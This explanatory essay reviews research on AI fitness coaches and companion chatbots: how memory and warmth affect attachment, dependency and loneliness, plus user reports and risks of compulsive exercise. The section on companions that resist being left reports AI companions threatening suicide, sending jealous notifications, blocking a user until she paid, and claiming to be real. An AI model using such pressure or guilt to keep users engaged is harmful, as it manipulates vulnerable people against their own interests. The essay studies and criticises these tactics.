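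Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the model may have struck people as overfamiliar. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. A fitness coach built on an ordinary model may therefore be fairly warm before its developers add a name or a mascot. Making it less warm might have little downside, since people found cold models just as helpful.

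*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people felt closer to an AI when it was warmer and when it was more competent. Users may therefore become somewhat attached to any coach that is good at its job, even one that isn't especially warm.

### Number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but wanted it less, and 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less. The researchers describe this last pattern as a sign of dependency forming.

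To compare the groups, they used a measure from epidemiology. The number needed to harm is how many people must have an exposure for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more showed the dependency pattern, a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with cold ones. The difference between personal and political topics was also one in 23. Between people who discussed personal topics with a warm model and people who discussed politics with a cold one, the difference was one in 11, or roughly 27% compared with 18%.

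Suppose a gym chain gives all 2,300 of its members an AI coach. If the trial's figures applied to them, choosing a warm coach over a cold one would produce the dependency pattern in 100 more people (2,300 ÷ 23). If the warm coach also drew members into talking about their personal lives, while the cold one kept to impersonal subjects, the increase would be about 209 people (2,300 ÷ 11). In that second case, a total of about 620 members would show the pattern, but about 410 of them would have shown it with the cold coach too.

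Not all of those members would be in trouble, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 5 to 6 could count. Sadness tended to rise for everyone, so even a slight drop in liking could put a person in this group. The evidence is also weaker for warmth alone than for the combination. The one-tailed p-value is .025 for warmth alone, which would be about .05 in a two-tailed test, and .002 for the combination.

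Kirk and colleagues planned these tests for warmth, topic and the two together. They published no number needed to harm for memory, so the figure of 11 does not measure the risk of a coach that remembers its users.

Gym members could also stop using the coach. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment that gave people either a companion chatbot or word games as a daily task, then asked about their habits four weeks after it ended. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 14 had kept using the chatbot for at least a few days, compared with 40 who had kept playing the games. Only six were still using the chatbot after four weeks. Evidently, people who feel sad when a chatbot goes away don't always return to it, at least when researchers chose it for them.

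### Newer experiments that vary memory

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested a larger range of memory designs. It randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and analysed the 992 who finished. Participants talked to their chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand, and the third received no information about the user.

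People again noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the questionnaire profile and 4.16 with neither. Closeness grew from one session to the next in all three groups, so talking to the same chatbot repeatedly was enough to make people feel closer to it, even without personalisation.

Memory may have affected what people said. The number of personal details in the chat logs grew faster over the five days with memory than without it (p = .011). The average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may have been sharing more without realising it. These counts were exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct the result on growth for the number of tests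 they ran.

After the last session, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. In another exploratory result, people who had used the version with memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation (0.17 standard deviations, p = .027), but no more of its impossible ones. If this holds up, a coach's memory might make users slightly more willing to try sensible exercise suggestions without making them more willing to try unreasonable ones.

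The questionnaire version resembles a fitness app that takes a detailed history at sign-up and never updates it. After five days, people with that version were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people whose chatbot knew nothing. Memory of past conversations brought no such benefit. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a form feels more like a machine, while one that remembers past conversations feels more like a person and is easier to substitute for one. Their explanation for this single difference is a guess, but the difference would matter to a runner deciding whether to see a physiotherapist about a sore knee.

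The first session shows how hard it is to vary memory alone. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, but its users were less inclined to take advice than users of the ordinary chatbot, probably because it had extra instructions about how to personalise replies. Kirk and colleagues' model also received an instruction to use its memory, so both trials tested memory together with an instruction to use it.

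*Not Forgotten* (2026) reports a more favourable result with a humanoid robot head called Kim. Each of the 43 participants met one version that remembered past meetings and one that did not. They trusted the version with memory more and found it warmer. But memory did not make the robot seem significantly more alive, and only 27 of the 43 preferred the version with memory, which is not a significant majority. Meeting both versions probably made the contrast easier to notice than in a trial where people meet only one. A physical face may also make being remembered feel more personal than it does in a text chat.

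The study closest to a fitness coach added sensor history to remembered conversation. Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MEM-STRESS*, followed 60 adults who talked to a stress-management chatbot every other day for four weeks. Both versions kept summaries of past chats. One also had data on sleep, heart rate and activity from an Oura ring, which the software stored in three layers:

1. It archived every measurement, about 160 a day.
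2. It compared the previous day with the person's own average and wrote a plain statement of each change, treating anything under 5% as stable.
3. A language model used those statements and the chat summaries to write a cautious account of how the person seemed to be doing.

The chatbot received only the second and third layers, because language models handle long lists of raw figures poorly. Unlike Beebo, it therefore did not have to look up the data itself. It was told to prioritize the person's own account if that conflicted with the ring's data. The chatbot with ring data mentioned physical activity in 71.8% of sessions.

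Of the people with the ring, 44.4% praised the personalisation, compared with 14.3% of the others. Their perceived stress fell by 14.2%, compared with 3.6% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shimgekar and colleagues also did not assign people to the groups at random. They recruited them with different flyers, and the people who answered the one inviting them to try a smart ring may already have been keener on health technology. Wearing the ring is also a form of self-monitoring, which may have had its own effect. Because both chatbots remembered past conversations, the study can't isolate the effect of that kind of memory.

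### A month of ChatGPT, by topic

MIT and OpenAI ran an experiment that provides more evidence about conversation topics than about memory. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, and to text or one of two voices.

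In their revised analysis, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned topic or voice on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT or problematic use. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on these measures. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because people who were already lonely or struggling may have used it more.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same 981 people, found that topics did affect whom they wanted to talk to. At the start and end of the month, participants had answered whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. They could say yes to both.

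| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, start → end | Would choose a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After a month of personal conversations with an AI, far more people would still choose a human than an AI. But their willingness to choose a human had dropped by about 10 percentage points, while it barely changed among people who discussed non-personal topics. The drop is relevant to the worry that software displaces other people, but it is a change in what people said they would do. Fang and colleagues found no matching change in how much participants actually socialised.

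The groups also differed before the daily chats began, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If participants were split equally into three groups of about 330, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Selective dropout may have contributed, because 2,539 people had enrolled and the researchers excluded anyone who missed too many tasks or surveys. After Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preference, the personal group still had three times the odds of choosing AI at the end, but the adjustment can't remove other differences between the groups.

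Two shorter experiments in the same paper support a real effect. People first said whether they would prefer to talk to an AI or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, and they spent five minutes describing a recent emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The shift occurred even among people who had originally wanted a human. However, people rated the AI clearly better than a human listener only if they had originally wanted an AI. People who choose a coaching app may therefore take to it more than people whose step counter adds a coach in an update.

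### Is talk about training personal?

When a coach asks whether Nadia did her three runs and suggests Thursday for the next one, the conversation is non-personal. If the results from MIT and OpenAI apply, a month of such conversations should hardly change whom she turns to for comfort. But coaches also ask why people skipped a run, and the answer might be an illness, a row at home or shame about being seen in shorts. Kirk and colleagues classed health as a personal topic, along with careers and relationships.

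The free-choice group is probably the better comparison for a coach that people can talk to about anything. Only 9.6% of that group's conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Yet the share who would choose AI for personal matters rose by 9.5 points, almost as much as in the personal group. A coach may therefore change where people turn for emotional support even if few of their conversations with it are about that. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to argue that people drift into emotional use and that regulators should cap memory in emotional conversations.

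Shi and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings, or if they had often told it about their problems. Questions about personal information did not predict the choice. The analysis was correlational, but it suggests that a coach could ask about injuries and shift patterns with less risk than consoling someone after every missed workout, though a discouraged runner may need the consolation.

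Ordinary coaching involves less conversation than these experiments did. Participants talked for at least five minutes a day, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial they were paid to. By the end of the Bloom study, people with Beebo spent about half that long each day in the whole app. But people may keep a fitness coach for years, and none of these experiments lasted much longer than a month. They also didn't measure exercise, so they can't show whether people would run less with a colder coach.

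These experiments also don't rule out an indirect effect, in which memory turns an impersonal relationship into a personal one. Kirk and colleagues assigned the subject of every conversation, so memory had little chance to do this. In everyday use, if Nadia mentions that she missed a run because of an argument with her sister, a coach that remembers may ask about the sister next week, and soon they are discussing the family. The faster growth in personal details that Akbulut and colleagues counted would fit this, although their participants were already discussing relationships. A developer who wanted to avoid this effect could have the coach record only that a family matter disrupted the week, which is enough to adjust the plan.

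## Studies of people who keep an AI companion for months

Experiments on memory and warmth rarely last longer than a month, so most evidence about longer relationships comes from surveys, interviews and chat logs. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and other invented personas. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. Those who were more involved with chatbots by then spent less time with other people and had slightly lower wellbeing. The chatbots may not have caused either, because people with little company have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

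### A year on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues measured involvement by how much chatting had become part of everyday life, how much people used chatbots for companionship, and how much they confided in them. To measure wellbeing, the researchers asked about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support from others. Only the second survey included a question about how much time people spent with others in person.

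By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. People who had used them intensively at the start were more likely to have continued. A year later, they also used chatbots more for company and confided in them more, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had done so at first.

The link with wellbeing was small. For each standard deviation of more intensive use, people spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations of higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

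−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Reduced human contact accounts for only about a quarter of the link with lower wellbeing (−0.02 of −0.08). The −0.06 that remained after the researchers allowed for contact was not statistically significant (p = .074), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact is the main explanation. But a result can miss significance without being zero, so most of the link may have some other explanation.

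Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return. Few of them had refused, since about 700 of the 743 were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. But people with higher wellbeing or heavier chatbot use at the start were less likely to return, which could distort the results. The wellbeing analysis therefore includes a Heckman correction, which has two steps:

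1. A statistical model estimates each person's chance of answering the second survey. It uses their first answers, age, gender and relationship status, and the number of Prolific tasks they had completed successfully.
2. The researchers turn that estimate into a number called the inverse Mills ratio, which is higher for people who returned against the odds, and add it to the wellbeing models as another variable.

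The number of Prolific tasks helps because it strongly predicts who returns and has no obvious effect on wellbeing, although people who answer many online surveys may also go out less. The correction can't account for differences that the first survey didn't measure.

Even if no one had dropped out, the study could not have shown what caused what. The figures for human contact, wellbeing and later chatbot use all come from the second survey, and there is no earlier figure for contact. Moving to a new city during the year, for example, could have led someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. The study also did not compare companions with and without memory.

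### Short-term relief from loneliness

Experiments show more clearly that companions can relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues tested chatbots instructed to be friendly and caring. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that people felt less lonely over a day and over a week, while an ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and the researchers attributed the benefit to feeling heard.

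According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the person in that comparison was a stranger. The review also describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned peer. The study may have favoured the humans, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. In a third study, college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks had better wellbeing than students who did not receive the app.

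*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effects. Most of those trials did not follow participants beyond eight weeks.

These results are compatible with the Character.AI survey, because a chat can make someone less lonely for an evening even if a habit of chatting can take up evenings they would otherwise have spent with friends.

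### Two weeks without AI assistants

An experiment that took AI away from regular users provides better evidence that it displaces human contact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants.

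The people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also met people in person more often and felt better supported, but their general mood and wellbeing did not change significantly. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the two-week group said they had turned to people for help or company they would normally have sought from AI, and about 42% noticed little or no change.

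An AI fitness coach could displace contact with other people in the same way, even if its users never became fond of it. Someone who asks the coach how to train on a sore knee has one less reason to ask a neighbor who runs, and talking to the neighbor might have led to a run together.

The experiment has limits, because participants knew what they were giving up and may have tried to make up for it. It also removed every assistant at once, so it doesn't show the effect of a single coaching app. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not among those who spent more time on it each day. Long-standing users may have had more stored memory, but they also had more time to form habits.

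### Companions that resist being left

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Six used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

The companions asked question after question, claimed to need care and pushed for a more intense relationship. One threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. Another sent notifications to a woman while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with someone else. A third blocked its user after quarrels, and she used up her free messages trying to reconcile, so she had to pay to continue.

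Some of these relationships felt real to users because the companion remembered what they had told it. One woman said her companion brought up small details from days earlier, which made her feel he "had genuinely remembered" them. Another, who had used Replika for support before an exam, grew fond of it as it learned about her, and it "became more than a tool". When she decided to delete the app, its farewell made her doubt the decision.

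Some companions also insisted that they were real. Such claims could matter because *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that a companion's psychological impact was associated with how much users believed it had agency, felt they had a relationship with it, and engaged with it.

Chen and Hiniker argue that companies profit from these behaviours and design companions to show them. Their interviews establish what the companions did, but not always why. For example, another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. The researchers recruited on social media and contacted people who had posted about their relationships, so the sample can't show how common such behaviour is. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, so the companions' behaviour did not always keep users from leaving.

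A coach could use much milder versions of the same tactics, such as saying "I was sad when you didn't come on Thursday." It would then be asking the user to look after it, which could make a missed workout harder to admit. A useful question would be "Did you manage Thursday's run?"

### Fourteen signs of overreliance

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tried to identify when relying on a companion becomes a problem. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They used earlier research to list 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They looked for both in 114 chat histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play.

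At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 histories (63%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any of these behaviours. The table lists some of the behaviours, with invented examples of how each might look with a fitness coach.

| Behaviour | Histories with it, out of 114 | Possible example with a coach |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | Asking how the coach's own weekend was |
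| Sharing private life | 35 | Explaining that a row at home ruined the week |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | Accepting its view of a sore knee |
| Depending on it for comfort | 16 | Turning to it after every bad run |
| Letting it judge one's feelings | 13 | Asking whether disappointment at a slow time is justified |
| Seeing no need to talk to others | 5 | Giving up a running partner because the coach is enough |
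| Returning compulsively | 1 | Reopening the chat again and again despite trying to stop |

The 63% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the first two behaviours make up 62% of all the instances and both can be harmless. A coach can only plan around a user's private life if the user describes it. The last two behaviours, which are closer to emotional reliance, were rare.

Nguyen and colleagues found harm in 12 chat histories, or 10.5%. Harm often occurred alongside the 14 behaviours, but some of that association is there by definition, because "emotional dependence" is listed as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm. Of the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, half had histories spanning no more than a few hours, though the average was 92 days.

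Language models met the researchers' standard for detecting 12 of the 14 behaviours. They missed every case of the two rarest, seeing no need to talk to others and returning compulsively. A developer who relied on such a detector might get many warnings about people who confide in a coach but none about someone who has stopped seeing friends. The test also used one positive example for every four negatives, and a detector would raise more false alarms where the behaviours are rarer.

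### CareCall, a weekly call that remembers

CareCall, a South Korean public-health service, is more like a fitness coach than a romantic companion is. Once a week, it phones people who live alone and spends two or three minutes asking about their meals, sleep, health and activity. The company NAVER added memory in September 2022. After each call, a model summarises what the person said about health, meals, sleep, pets and places they visit. The software also removes outdated notes, such as one about a clinic visit for leg pain once treatment has ended. The Columbia coach that kept asking about a healed ankle did not update its information this way.

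*Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared 66 users of the version with memory to 81 users of the earlier version. It analysed 1,252 calls in total, all from each person's first ten weeks. Some of the researchers were from NAVER.

| Remarks per 100 calls | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Details about health problems | 59 | 27 |
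| Details about medical care | 32 | 13 |
| Details about physical activity | 12 | 22 |
| Appreciation of the caller | 88 | 50 |

People with the memory version gave more detail about their health and thanked the caller more often. One man had complained that he was talking to an answering machine. He began to share more after the caller remembered his back pain, and later mentioned his psychiatric medication. The version without memory asked a woman with leg pain whether she exercised regularly, and she replied that she couldn't even walk.

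The third row of the table shows that people said less about physical activity when the caller had memory, probably because calls were limited to 15 exchanges and the designers had prioritized health and meals. A fitness coach could have a similar problem. What a coach remembers influences what it asks about, so one with many notes about injuries could leave little time to discuss training.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of memory. Jo and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the versions, which ran in different districts and at different times. They also excluded 27 people from the memory group because the software had never brought up anything from an earlier call. Some of those people may have said too little for it to remember, and leaving them out would make the memory group look more talkative. The newer version had also received extra training on example conversations.

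In interviews with nine users, the AI caller's memory sometimes seemed to encourage both accountability and reliance. One man put off errands so that he would be at home for the Tuesday call. A woman said the caller "feels more caring than human beings". The users were isolated, though, and having a weekly call to look forward to may have done them good. Public officials also monitored the recordings and contacted people who seemed unwell, so users were confiding in people as well as a machine. The study did not measure whether anyone exercised more, saw fewer people or became distressed when a call did not come.

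Being remembered could also be discouraging. Some people with chronic pain gave the same short answer every week, and the questions reminded them that they weren't improving. Quan and colleagues gave 19 people a support companion with memory for two weeks. They found that forgotten corrections and repeated advice made it harder for the companion to adapt. Participants wrote shorter messages over time but rated the conversations as more helpful. People may need to explain less to a coach that remembers them, so more disclosure is not always a sign of a better coach.

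### From practical help to emotional support

CareCall began with health questions, and some users came to value it for its company. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that emotional dependence usually develops this way. Shi and colleagues compare it to friendship at work, which forms when two people are collaborating on a task and one mentions something personal and the other responds kindly. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tense email may start complaining about the colleague it is addressed to.

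Shi and colleagues also argue that a good experience changes people's view of what AI can offer, so they turn to it again. In their account, friends come to seem less dependable by comparison, because AI is available at midnight and never gets too tired to listen. They call this path dependence, meaning that early choices make the same choice more likely later. Their main evidence is the 28-day ChatGPT experiment, in which people who discussed personal matters became more willing to choose AI for support.

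Coaching gives users many chances to take the first step, since people often skip runs for personal reasons. A coach also tends to ask about a missed run while the user is still disappointed, and it may be the only one who knows about it. Nadia might not bother a friend with a bad training week, but she has to give the coach some explanation.

The second step is less certain for a coach that keeps mostly to training, because non-personal conversations barely changed people's preferences in that experiment. Shi and colleagues also cite posts from an online community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not been looking for one. These posts show that drift happens but not how often, because people who used a chatbot for work and never grew attached to it had no reason to join.

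The Character.AI survey suggests that users drift only modestly toward seeing a chatbot as a companion over a year. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217. But the share who called the chatbot a tool, assistant or system fell only from 43.8% to 40.5%, and the share who called it a romantic partner rose from 3.3% to 3.6%. Most of these people had chosen an app that offers many characters to befriend, so users of a fitness coach would probably drift less.

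Shi and colleagues cite a survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support, but also company reports in which only about 3% of interactions involved it. A coaching company that looked only at its average conversation could easily miss the users who had come to confide in the coach.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Losing a companion can show how much someone relied on it. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier research on the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users experienced the closure as the end of a relationship and reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

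Companies can also alter a companion without closing the app. In early 2023 Replika's makers removed erotic role-play, and some users said the partner they knew was gone. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users after protests, and removed it again in February 2026. Many people posted about their distress in both cases, but those who posted were probably the most upset, so their posts are a poor guide to how common distress was.

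Smaller changes can also upset users. In the chat histories that Nguyen and colleagues studied, one woman complained that her companion had stopped sending her imaginary flowers and poems. A man told Replika that his wife was unfaithful and was furious when it responded by asking his name.

A user's relationship with a coach that remembers them depends on both the stored notes and the model that uses them, and the company can change either one. If Nadia's coach lost its notes, the loss would mainly affect its advice. She would have to explain her knee again, which is annoying but easy, though it could also hurt that the coach had forgotten months of her effort. If the company kept the notes but replaced a warm model with a brisk one, the change would mainly affect the bond. The coach might seem like a stranger who had read her file, even though her plan would still spare her knee.

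The experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that losing access to AI need not be distressing. Participants who went without it for two weeks became less lonely, and their mood did not worsen significantly. But they mostly used AI for practical tasks, had agreed to stop in return for $40 a week, and knew they could use it again afterwards. People unwilling to go two weeks without their companion probably would not have signed up.

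## Fitness coaches in everyday use, and users at risk of compulsive exercise

In published accounts of commercial fitness coaches, users express irritation more often than attachment. They complain that a coach is generic, repeats itself or keeps bringing up something they mentioned once, and some turn it off. A smaller group may face a more serious danger, because a coach that keeps asking about missed workouts could encourage someone who already exercises too much.

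### A week with WHOOP Coach

For *Give and Take*, Loerakker, Stefanidi and colleagues (2025) lent WHOOP trackers to 36 people from eight European countries for two weeks. The tracker's app included WHOOP Coach, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person had access to the coach for only one of the two weeks, chosen at random. The researchers interviewed participants after each week and read their chats with the coach.

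Most participants were underwhelmed, mainly because the replies were generic. One woman asked whether she was keeping consistent bedtimes, but the coach gave her tips on how to be consistent. It advised a triathlete to drink more before a hard day, which he already knew to do. Some people gave up after one unimpressive exchange, and less active people often couldn't think of anything to ask.

The coach was more useful to people with a precise question. One woman wanted to reach the app's daily target for strain, WHOOP's measure of exertion, and the coach told her that a 40-minute run would take her to 9.8 of the 12 points she needed. Loerakker and colleagues call this pattern "give and take", meaning that users get personal answers only if they supply enough data and ask specific questions. They also suspect that some active users mistook generic advice for personal advice. The coach seemed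 to treat everyone as if they wanted to perform better, which these users did.

In a different kind of error, the coach told one participant, who called it enlightening, that she had logged a magnesium supplement 21 times in the past 90 days and that it had helped her recovery. She had been using the tracker for only two weeks. The study's 36 participants shared ten accounts, so some of those entries probably came from an earlier user of her account.

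Two other women had stronger feelings. One was sleeping badly, and the app and its coach kept bringing up her "sleep debt" without helping her reduce it. She said this made her furious and sad, and that seeing the messages in the morning lowered her motivation. The woman with the strain target missed the coach when the researchers switched it off, and wrote in her diary that its absence "frustrates me". She had used it to plan workouts, so this looks more like losing a handy tool than emotional reliance, and a week is very little time to become attached.

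### Nine weeks of running with ChatGPT

*Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (Lee, 2025) describes a longer relationship with a coach, but its only user was Lee himself. He was 25 and did not run regularly. In July 2025 he told ChatGPT to coach him for a half marathon nine weeks later, and he uploaded a summary of each workout. At the start he could run about 2 km at just under eight minutes per kilometre. He finished the race at about 6:30 per kilometre, or roughly 2 hours 17 minutes, slightly over his target of 2:15.

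A beginner who trains for nine weeks usually improves, so Lee may have done as well with a printed plan, though it could not have rearranged his week when a baseball game clashed with an 18 km run. ChatGPT moved the run to Thursday and kept the hard sessions apart. When his hip began to pinch, it suggested shorter sessions and strengthening exercises. It also explained why a beginner should do most of his running slowly, which made Lee more willing to run slowly.

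ChatGPT helped much less with motivation. It encouraged Lee when he asked, but he often didn't open the chat in weeks when his motivation was low, which was when he most needed support. A coach that sends its own reminders, as Bloom's does, could avoid part of this problem.

The case also shows that a coach can give sound advice and then depart from it. ChatGPT told Lee to increase his distance by 5–10% a week. He ran less than 10 km in the first week and about 200 km in August, an average of 45 km a week. At 10% a week, going from 10 km to 45 km would take about 16 weeks. Yet one of ChatGPT's own schedules for early September came to about 45 km. Lee recommends that future coaches have firm limits on weekly increases that the model cannot exceed.

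Lee mentions in his acknowledgements that he has had five operations on his right knee. His opening instruction to ChatGPT gave his weight, height, goal and free time, but not his knee trouble. A human coach would probably have asked about old injuries before planning anything. An AI coach's memory does little for safety if it lacks the most important fact.

### Google's coach in the press

Journalists have written more about Google's coach than about the others covered here, and Bhatia gives one of the more balanced accounts. He liked the short summaries because they saved him from studying graphs. He also asked the coach to compare his sleep on days with and without exercise, and learned that he had slept very slightly better on the days without. He would not have noticed this himself, but such a small difference over one month is no reason to exercise less.

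Bhatia's main complaint was that the coach kept bringing up things he had mentioned once, such as his bedtime supplements. A colleague and several people on Reddit had the same problem. He now hesitates to ask the coach about his health and asks Gemini, Google's general chatbot, instead. In the CareCall study, by contrast, people said more about their health to a caller that remembered them. This may be because CareCall's software removed outdated notes, while Bhatia could find no way to correct what the coach had stored about him.

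Other reports were harsher. In June, *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* (Blake, 2026) reported that some users called the advice "unhinged" and could not wait for their trial to end. TechRadar quoted one complaint that the coach "inanely comments on things you've already done". In *Google Health Update Lets You Get Rid of the Coach*, Kellen (2026) recalled being excited about the app at its launch in May, but by August was telling readers how to remove its main new feature. *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?* (Persaud, 2026) gave similar instructions in November.

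In *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike*, Stinson (2026) collected complaints about long, obvious or outdated messages and contradictory advice, but also found users who considered these faults minor. Stinson reports that Google released an update in October that addressed problems with the coach's memory and customisation, so Bhatia's criticisms from August may be partly out of date. Some users were still dissatisfied at the end of November.

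These accounts, like the posts about lost companions, show that a particular failure can happen, and often how, but not how common it is. Only 3% of voters in a reader poll in Bhatia's article chose AI coaching as the most important thing in a health app, but that is about four of 126 people. Loerakker and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and most of their participants were in their twenties and thirties.

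These sources are also likely to miss the users who matter most for questions about harm. Someone who depends on a coach may see nothing to complain about. A person who exercises compulsively may be delighted with an app that praises every workout, and may be hiding the problem from everyone else.

### When exercise becomes compulsive

Exercise is compulsive when a person feels driven to do it and finds it hard to stop, even when it causes harm. Typical signs are guilt or anxiety after a missed session, training through illness or injury, and giving up work or social life to fit in more exercise. The amount of exercise is not enough to tell whether it is compulsive. Someone who runs for four hours a week and panics at missing one of them may be more compulsive than a marathon runner who trains for ten hours a week and enjoys a day off.

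Taranis, Touyz and Meyer (2011), in *Disordered Eating and Exercise*, developed the Compulsive Exercise Test, a questionnaire with five parts: exercising by rule and to avoid feeling bad, exercising to control weight, exercising to improve mood, not enjoying exercise, and keeping to a rigid routine. A fitness app would count some of these as success, because a user who never misses a planned session has perfect adherence even if they exercise out of dread rather than pleasure.

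Compulsive exercise often occurs alongside disordered eating, a broad term for harmful eating habits such as severe restriction, bingeing, or vomiting after meals. People can have these habits without meeting the criteria for an eating disorder such as anorexia or bulimia. The two problems can reinforce each other, for example when someone runs to make up for a meal or eats less because they missed a run. A coach that tracks both food and exercise could end up helping users calculate how much to exercise or cut back on food to compensate.

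### Trackers, calorie apps and symptoms

*Calorie counting and fitness tracking technology* (Simpson and Mazzeo, 2017) surveyed 493 college students. Those who tracked calories worried more about eating and restricted their food more, and those who used fitness trackers had more symptoms of eating disorders. *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders* (Levinson, Fewell and Brosof, 2017) surveyed 105 people with an eating disorder about the calorie-counting app MyFitnessPal. About three quarters had used it, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder.

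Both studies were cross-sectional, with people questioned at a single point in time, so they can't show whether the apps caused the symptoms. A person who already restricts food has an obvious reason to want a calorie counter. The patients' own view deserves some weight because they knew what they had used the app for, but they could not know how ill they would have become without it.

Experiments have been more reassuring. Jospe, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Self-monitoring has no adverse effect on disordered eating in adults seeking treatment for obesity*, randomly assigned 250 adults to a control group or to one of several kinds of monitoring, including daily weighing and calorie counting with an app. After a year, monitoring had not increased disordered eating. Hahn, Kaciroti and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Dietary Self-Monitoring to Undergraduate Women via a Calorie Counting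 App*, had young women count calories for about a month and also found no increase in eating disorder risk compared with a control group.

Both kinds of evidence may be right, because they concern different people. Hahn and colleagues enrolled only women at low risk of an eating disorder, and Jospe and colleagues studied people who wanted treatment for obesity. A calorie app could be harmless to most users and still give someone with an eating disorder a more precise way to restrict food. Researchers can hardly test this by randomly assigning patients to an app that might make them worse. Both trials were also about monitoring food and weight, so they provide little evidence on exercise targets and none on a coach that brings up last week's promises.

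### Guilt and broken streaks

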